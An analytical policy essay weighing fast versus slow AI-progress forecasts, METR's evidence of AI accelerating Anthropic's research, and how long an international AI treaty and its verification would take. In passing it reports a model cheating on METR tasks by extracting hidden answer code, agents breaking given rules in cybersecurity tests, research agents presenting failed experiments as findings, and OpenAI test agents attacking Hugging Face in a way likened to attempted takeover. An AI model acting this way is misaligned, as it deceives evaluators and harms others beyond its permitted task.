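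They also argue that nonproliferation would take great effort and would not last. Nuclear nonproliferation has required the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent physical constraint on AI, since the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the leading systems within months. Restricting AI to a few developers would also leave many organisations dependent on the same models, so one flaw could affect them all.

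The claim about bottlenecks is easier to accept for systems a few months behind the frontier than for the frontier itself. Erdil expects slow progress partly because AI needs so many chips. Chips are physical, so governments can count and restrict them. A negotiator who accepts Erdil's reasoning therefore has more reason to consider limits on computing power than one who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor call US export controls on chips a modest measure, but think they do much less to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

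The choice between the two policies is hard because each can worsen the problem the other is meant to address. Open-weight models spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but they would make a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work. They recommend starting with measures that help in either case, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They would promote open models cautiously and stay ready to change course.

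### The cost of acting on speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by AI acting against its users' intentions a "speculative" risk, because the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think that probabilities for AI disasters have no comparable basis, and that a government loses legitimacy if it restricts people's freedom based on them. But the asteroid comparison is weakened by the fact that astronomers had seven years and knew better measurements would come, while governments can't be sure they will have as much notice with AI.

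Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, made an earlier version of this argument before the first global AI safety summit. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) described AI as part of a long trend towards using more data and mathematics in everyday life. He wanted leaders to ask whether fear of superintelligence was drawing effort away from known problems such as bias and privacy. That summer, leading companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House that applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

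He also worried that governments would use superintelligence to justify costly policies. For instance, believing it was imminent could push Washington towards harsher technology restrictions on China and increase the risk of conflict. If leaders treated AI as a security matter, they would discuss it in bodies such as the G7, where poorer countries and civil rights groups have little voice.

Some of O'Shaughnessy's reasons are weaker now. He suggested that progress might stall without new breakthroughs or become too expensive to continue, but AI systems kept improving and companies kept funding them. Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the argument is stronger because it allows for rapid progress in AI methods. O'Shaughnessy's warnings about cost still apply, though less to an inexpensive measure, such as a meeting between officials, than to a broad trade restriction.

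### Could a company automate its own research first?

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, debate the main reply to the slow forecast, which is that AI companies can automate their own research first. Cotra fears that companies will apply AI almost entirely to their own research, with little effect on outsiders until very capable systems emerge. Cautious professions such as medicine may determine when the last job is automated, but Cotra wants to know where the first disaster could happen, since people who use AI to do harm will not wait for regulators to approve it.

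Narayanan argues that AI will affect the rest of the world gradually, whatever happens inside the companies, because an AI cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. He and Kapoor also argue, in Asterisk, that the most capable systems will themselves need feedback from real use. Erdil thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that many software improvements only work with large amounts of computing power. He still gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, AI would speed up algorithmic progress tenfold for at least a few months without much growth in the stock of chips.

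These answers are stronger for the economy than for security, because a small group of operators could use a powerful cyber weapon without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI. Cotra asked Narayanan what he would do if a trial showed that AI could teach random high-school students to make smallpox. He preferred to control the materials, but could accept some kind of pause if the evidence was compelling and the pause would keep the technology from attackers.

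Narayanan and Kapoor admit in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They add that they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, because their claims depend on each other.

Narayanan told Cotra that if AI could apply what it learned from games and simulations to messy real-world tasks, that would count against his view that the outside world limits progress. He would see it as very strong evidence against that view if companies were rapidly letting their own AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. He supports transparency about how companies use AI internally, because outsiders would otherwise struggle to know.

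## What does the evidence of 2025 and 2026 show?

Between early 2025 and late 2026, AI systems improved very quickly at tasks that a computer can grade automatically, while nine in ten executives in a large survey reported that AI had no effect on their firms. Both results are consistent with either forecast, so the most direct evidence on the dispute is about how much AI speeds up AI research. The best of that evidence dates from November 2026.

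### Longer tasks

To measure time horizons, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

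The first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for the best models of the time. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised its estimates in January 2026. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, horizons had doubled about every three and a half months since 2024. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the older trend.

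METR then ran short of tasks that were hard enough. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent sometimes fails. When an agent completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a handful of very long ones, and rescoring one or two of them can change the estimate substantially.

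Cheating also made the models' abilities harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were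 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The growth in horizons favours the fast forecast, which is based on it. But METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Each comes with full instructions and a clear test of success, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours without knowing the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Someone who holds the slow forecast can therefore accept METR's measurements and still doubt that they apply to most jobs.

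### Index scores and new benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no upper limit like the one METR reached, because Epoch can add harder tests as models pass the old ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling the computing power used to train a model adds about 4.5 points, and multiplying it by ten adds about 15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in use by the summer of 2026, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By these estimates, the gain is equivalent to training with about 12 times as much computing power.

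The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a problem for every such index. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how many times better it is. A small step on a test could require a huge advance in ability, or almost none, so a graph of scores can't show whether AI is accelerating. Linking scores to computing power only partly solves this, since it shows how much computing power a point takes but not how much ability it represents.

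Individual benchmarks have gone out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an AI system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software OpenAI helped design and 62.7% with the foundation's neutral software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The foundation said that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, because the benchmark's closed puzzles lack the complexity of the real world.

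Other benchmarks still look hard. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on work in 11 valuable fields, including chip design, finance and biology, and the best model scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law, although agents had up to eight hours for each task. Safety filters held some models back in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so their scores there understate what they can do.

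A low score on a new benchmark is weak evidence for the slow forecast, because designers choose tasks that current models fail. Scores can also rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, from nearly zero to more than 60% in six months. Rapid saturation of benchmarks is also weaker evidence for the fast forecast than it seems, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect it too.

### How often agents succeed

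Most employers would not accept a worker who failed half the time, so METR also reports 80% horizons. On the type of curve METR uses, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and, for illustration, an 80% horizon a fifth as long, a little over three hours. Its 99% horizon would be less than five minutes.

METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. It expects them to grow at a similar rate to 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. If that is right, unreliability will delay automation but not prevent it. If horizons double every four months, the agent in the example would take about nine months to reach 80% reliability on 16-hour tasks and about two and a half years to reach 99%.

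Figures from real work suggest that the delay could be longer. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's account of its own research, estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to these numbers gives a 50% horizon that grew from roughly 50 minutes to more than two hours, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon stayed near 15 minutes.

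That second result is rough because it extends the curve well below the two-hour tasks it starts from. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that at 80% success, horizons inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

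Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. Success varies widely even among tasks of similar length. On tasks near its horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest, so rerunning an agent after a failure will often produce the same result.

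Poor reliability supports the slow forecast in fields where mistakes are dangerous or hard to detect. In the GDPx tests, models broke at least one of the rules they had been given in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts, which would be a serious concern if they were connected to a power grid. AI companies can tolerate more failure, since a researcher can run ten agents, test their code and keep the version that works. Models could therefore speed up AI research even with a success rate too low for hospitals.

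### AI doing AI research

Most figures on AI's contribution to AI research come from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. By October, its median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices. OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. When it asked separately how much of their team's staff they would give up, the median answer was 40%.

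These self-reported figures leave little doubt that researchers value the tools. They are much weaker evidence of faster progress, because a company can write eight times as much code without improving its models eight times as fast.

METR made the first detailed outside assessment between August and October 2026. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute had not caused the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic's progress without AI would have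 been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR's estimates of the effect ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists more of METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research.

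Outsiders can't check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

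The acceleration would not have been clear from the public record alone. METR's figure includes models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects rapid progress, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models could be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace. A foreign government that tracked only released products would have had good reason to doubt METR's conclusion.

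METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident about this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

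The finding favours the fast forecast, but a company can double its pace without starting an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, though no faster than before, so the doubling does not show that the feedback loop could sustain itself.

The test that Cunningham and colleagues proposed in September 2026 multiplies three numbers: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much research effort increases with a better model, and how much the model improves with better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. They set the first number at 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, and estimate the third at 6.5. The second must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which gives the threshold of about 15% more research per index point.

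Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9% per index point. They base this on Anthropic engineers who said that Claude made them four times as productive, a gain spread over 16 points, and they think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Later polls at Anthropic would give a higher figure. In October, staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the internal model were less than about five index points better than Mythos 5, productivity would have risen by more than 15% per point. But METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. The evidence moved towards the fast forecast between September and November, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it has reached the threshold.

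### Can agents do research by themselves?

METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do research on their own. They gave the central question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use, chips for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for a leading AI conference.

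The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The agents failed on judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them within ten hours and presented the failures as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents needed to start again, but they responded by adding caveats to their papers. They finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

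The sample of two papers is very small, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Narayanan and Kapoor helped run the trial. But Kirgis and colleagues published their reviews and logs, and saw similar failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, which has no stake in the slow forecast, also reported weak AI judgement in its November results.

The trial supports the slow forecast, but it is also compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, where people supplied the judgement while AI did more of the engineering, and the company progressed about twice as fast. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from improving measurable scores, agents with poor judgement could still produce much of the progress that the fast forecast predicts.

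### Use outside the AI companies

Measured effects on the wider economy are still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Productivity figures may miss some benefits. In another study, researchers asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn. Executives may also be slow to notice what their staff already do with AI. Still, if AI had begun to transform most firms, more than one answer in ten would probably have been positive.

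This is what the slow forecast predicts, but it is only weak evidence against the fast one, which does not depend on wide adoption. Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can profit most from the best models, so they left government, real estate and insurance out of their benchmark. If they are right, AI companies could earn enough to keep buying chips even while most firms saw little change.

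Public opposition could slow both AI research and adoption. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local protests. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion. County councils can also limit data-centre construction, though most accounts of the fast forecast treat the limits on chips and power as technical or financial.

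### What the two camps predicted together

In their joint article for Asterisk, the two camps tried to write down their shared expectations, some of which can now be checked. They thought AI might saturate all the standard benchmarks in the leading companies' 2025 reports, and possibly ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. AI has already saturated or nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3, depending on which software one accepts.

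Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with *AI 2027* about what saturating the benchmarks would mean. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* treated a few of the benchmarks, including some that METR uses, as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

The camps also agreed that AI might still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that OpenAI's models improved from 49.3% to 80% on the company's own test of everyday tasks in about nine months. But the prediction was about consistent success on real websites, and 80% on a company's own test falls short of that.

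They doubted that strong AGI would arrive before 2029. They also expected that people would still do most jobs early that year and that AI would be unable to discover new science independently. The rejected papers fit the last prediction, though the trial did not cover fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. The *AI 2027* forecasters agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029, and Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how they and others shortened their timelines after METR's report.

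Both camps also expected that automating parts of AI research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so", until strong AGI arrived, because the remaining human work would limit the pace. This shared prediction is now the hardest to judge, since a doubling of the pace might or might not count as dramatic. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

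The joint article also contains a list of policies that the two camps would support whichever forecast proved right:

- Keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions.
- Treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that it might act against its developers' intentions, and build safeguards that work even if it is.
- Fund research into alignment and ways of understanding AI systems.
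- Require developers to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors test models during and after training.
- Protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers.
- Build enough expertise in government to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Help useful AI products spread through the economy, including those that strengthen defences.
- Watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which both camps regard as dangerous.

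METR's work at Anthropic is a partial example of the audits they wanted. But Anthropic invited METR, the work covered only one company, and Anthropic could remove the most informative evidence. A government that relied on such an audit to detect a secret acceleration would depend on the company's willingness to be inspected.

### What would separate the forecasts

The joint article reported ongoing work on measurements that would distinguish its two futures in advance. Both camps expect more saturated benchmarks, more lines of code and another year of slow adoption, so these would not help much. The observations below would be more useful.

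| Observation | Expected under the fast forecast | Expected under the slow forecast | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra research from each index point | Rises above about 15% and stays there | Stays lower, or falls as chips, data or human judgement run short | About 9% in September 2026, probably rising |
| Agents' work on open-ended research | Experts begin to accept it | Engineering improves but judgement remains poor | Experts rejected both papers |
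| Gap between test results and real work | Narrows as skills carry over | Stays wide or grows | Naam finds it growing |
| Decisions inside AI companies | AI sets research priorities and directs large budgets | People continue to make the main decisions | Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant |

Companies hold most of the data for the first row. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how much of their research budgets they spend on staff, experiments and running AI agents. An easier step would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would help show how much a chip shortage would hold back AI researchers.

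Anyone with willing authors and enough money can repeat the research trial. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and newer models. One accepted paper could be luck, but regular acceptances across different kinds of question would remove one of the strongest reasons to doubt the fast forecast. Continued rejections would be weaker evidence against that forecast if the companies' own progress kept accelerating, since that would suggest they could keep advancing without this kind of research.

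If the pace of improvement fell back towards its earlier level over several generations of models while companies kept adding chips, METR's doubling would look like a temporary spurt. The comparison would have to include unreleased models, because a company might be holding back its best ones.

The economy would provide a later and less direct test. Rapid change in hospitals, courts and factories would be strong evidence against the slow forecast. But if AI research sped up sharply for several years while productivity at other firms grew at its usual rate, the fast camp would have been right about AI research and the slow camp about the economy.

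## Would an agreement begun now be ready in time?

If governments began negotiating an AI agreement in January 2027 and needed four years, it would take effect in January 2031. Under Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, the agreement would have about a 55% chance of being ready before AI matched top human experts. A forecast his group published in November 2026 probably implies a chance below 50%, while the answers of a large expert panel imply one above 90%.

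### What the forecasters expect

Forecasters predict dates for different milestones, so the table below defines the milestone for each forecast. Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* gives his own forecast and Kokotajlo's, which it breaks down by US presidential term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. The research group AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the results.

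| Forecast | What has to arrive | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 28% before January 2029, 35% in the four years after that, 13% in the next four, 24% later |
| Ord, early 2026 | AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | 10% within 3 years, about 20% within 5, 50% by 2038, 90% within 100 years |
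| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A single system that passes a long Turing test and several other tests, including assembling a model car | 50% by October 2032 |
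| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |

The institute's median of 2050 applies only if most of its panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which was given an 80% chance. Including the 20% chance that they don't agree, AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. The panel may also take some time to agree after a system has met the standard. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement, with a median of 2047.

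AI Impacts has asked its question since 2016, when the researchers' answer was 2061. In eight years the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. But the researchers gave 2098 as the date when machines could take over every occupation, 56 years later than their date for machines that do every task better. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. Only 10% of the researchers it invited replied, and those at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to, were probably underrepresented. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

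Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to be much help in estimating dates, but the disagreement over whether AGI already exists is another reason not to tie an agreement to the word "AGI".

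### The revision of November 2026

Kokotajlo's group revised its forecasts three times in 2026, each time to earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and began to rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

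The change on 10 November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implies about 18% for nearly the same milestone by the same date. Both new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount.

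The main reason was METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

They then extended the trend in several ways, which gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The closeness of these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data from one company. The group also published in a hurry, warned of possible errors, and could not confidently explain why its model had been wrong.

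Other people who expect rapid progress gave lower probabilities. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down. Mowshowitz (2026) describes Christiano's reasoning in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

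### How earlier forecasts did

Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares their predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

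Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn at an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. An AI system may have done so in September 2026, though nobody has yet formally validated the proof. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted in spring 2026 that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured one of more than three hours before the survey closed.

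Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, says he too underestimated how fast AI would progress. However, he adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The errors therefore suggest moving the panel's arrival dates somewhat earlier, but they are not evidence that the world will change suddenly once AI arrives.

Forecasters in the fast camp have also been wrong in the other direction. During 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2035. A ministry that had planned around his median would have slowed its work in late 2025 and had to speed up a year later. Negotiators can't keep changing the pace of a multi-year negotiation in this way.

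### How long treaties take

The table below lists six treaties in order of how long they took. Deciding when talks began requires some judgement. For example, countries signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, before they began to negotiate the Montreal Protocol's limits on particular chemicals.

| Treaty | Talks began | Signing | Took effect | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | about 2 years |
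| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | about 4½ years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | about 5 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | about 5½ years |
| START I, on US and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | about 12½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | about 17 years |

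The median time to signature was a little under four years, and the median time until a treaty took effect was just over five. Only the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect within six months of signing. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect more than four years after signing, because 65 countries had to ratify it first.

These figures leave out negotiations that failed, so they make treaty-making look faster and more reliable than it is. More than 180 countries have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty since 1996, but it is still not in force.

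In 2023, Oliver Guest of the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on restricting dangerous AI training runs. He counted from a shock that alarmed policymakers and the public enough to make extreme measures possible. His best guess was that a signed agreement would take about four years, with a 90% chance that it would take between two and eight.

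Guest began with the average negotiating times of five groups of past agreements:

- Strategic nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow took 3.4 years.
- The first agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons, such as the NPT, took 3.9 years.
- Inspection agreements between richer countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took 9.4 years.
- Multilateral agreements since 1945 took 2.9 years.
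- Security agreements that a great power had proposed took 3.2 years.

A weighted average gave 4.5 years. He shortened this to four because he expected fear of a catastrophe to hurry the negotiators, although he thought AI would be somewhat harder to verify than many of the weapons in his comparison.

Guest thought it 70% likely that the countries would be complying, formally or informally, within six months of signing. Judging by the table, this seems optimistic for a formal treaty, but two governments can start to follow an agreement before they ratify it. He was less confident that serious talks would happen at all, giving them only about a 40% chance even after such a shock and with determined lobbying.

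It is unclear whether the shock has come. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the attack unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, although the agents did not try to take over completely. Two months later, the United States announced its incident channel with China.

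Governments can evidently set up a channel in much less than the four years Guest estimates, but his agreement would ban some training runs and require inspections. If the shock came in July 2026, his estimate implies a signing in mid-2030, with a range from mid-2028 to mid-2034. If policymakers still aren't alarmed enough to accept such limits, the four years haven't started.

### Time to build verification

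When the NPT took effect in 1970, the IAEA was already 13 years old and could take on the inspections. AI has no such agency. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, If Anyone Builds It's model treaty to prevent superintelligence, would therefore create one, with divisions to track chips and check how people use them.

The draft would give countries 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and move them into facilities the agency could inspect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many small companies and universities as well as the largest data centres. *If Anyone Builds It* describes its numbers as guesses. Four months seems very short for work on this scale, especially in countries that don't know who owns the chips.

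Inspectors would also need a way to tell whether a chip was doing permitted or forbidden work. Guest thought that developing and testing such methods was the most useful thing to do before governments were ready to negotiate.

Experience with nuclear inspections supports starting early. The 9.4-year average in Guest's list is for agreements between countries and the IAEA that let it verify compliance with the NPT. Many of those countries took longer to settle the terms of inspection than the negotiators had taken to write the treaty.

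Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agreement takes four years to negotiate and its inspection system takes three years to build. The whole process takes seven years if engineers wait for the agreement to be signed, but can take four if they build the system during the talks. If talks begin in January 2027, building during them would raise the chance of being ready in time from about 34% to 55%, based on Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026.

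### Comparing lead times with arrival dates

An agreement is ready in time if it takes effect before AI arrives. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI arrives before January 2029 and a 35% chance that it arrives in the four years after that. If the 35% is spread evenly, half of it falls before January 2031, when a four-year negotiation begun in January 2027 would end. The negotiation would then have a 45.5% chance (28% + 17.5%) of finishing too late and a 54.5% chance of finishing in time.

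If the talks begin in January 2031 instead, they finish in January 2035. Half of the 13% chance for the following term also falls before that date, which leaves about a 30% chance of finishing in time. Waiting four years therefore lowers that chance by 24 percentage points, which is the probability that AI arrives between January 2031 and January 2035.

More generally, let F(t) be the probability that AI has arrived by time t. Talks that begin at time s and take L years finish before AI arrives with probability

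1 − F(s + L).

Starting d years later reduces this by

F(s + d + L) − F(s + L).

An early start therefore helps only if AI arrives between the two possible finishing dates. Four-year talks would finish in 2031 if they began in 2027, and in 2035 if they began in 2031. A minister who was certain that AI would arrive in 2028 would gain nothing by starting in 2027, because the talks would finish too late. A minister who was certain that it would arrive after 2040 would also gain nothing, because talks that began in 2031 would still finish in time. But a minister who was certain that it would arrive in 2033 would have reason to start in 2027, because talks that began in 2031 would finish too late.

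The table below applies this to the main forecasts. Each cell gives the chance that an agreement is ready in time if talks begin in January 2027, followed by the chance if they begin in January 2031.

| Forecast | Two-year lead time | Four-year lead time | Eight-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026, at 65% before 2028 | 31%, 16% | 23%, 13% | 13%, 9% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026, at 35% before 2028 | 57%, 29% | 43%, 24% | 24%, 17% |
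| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 72%, 37% | 55%, 31% | 31%, 22% |
| Ord, early 2026 | 90%, 72% | 80%, 64% | 64%, 50% |
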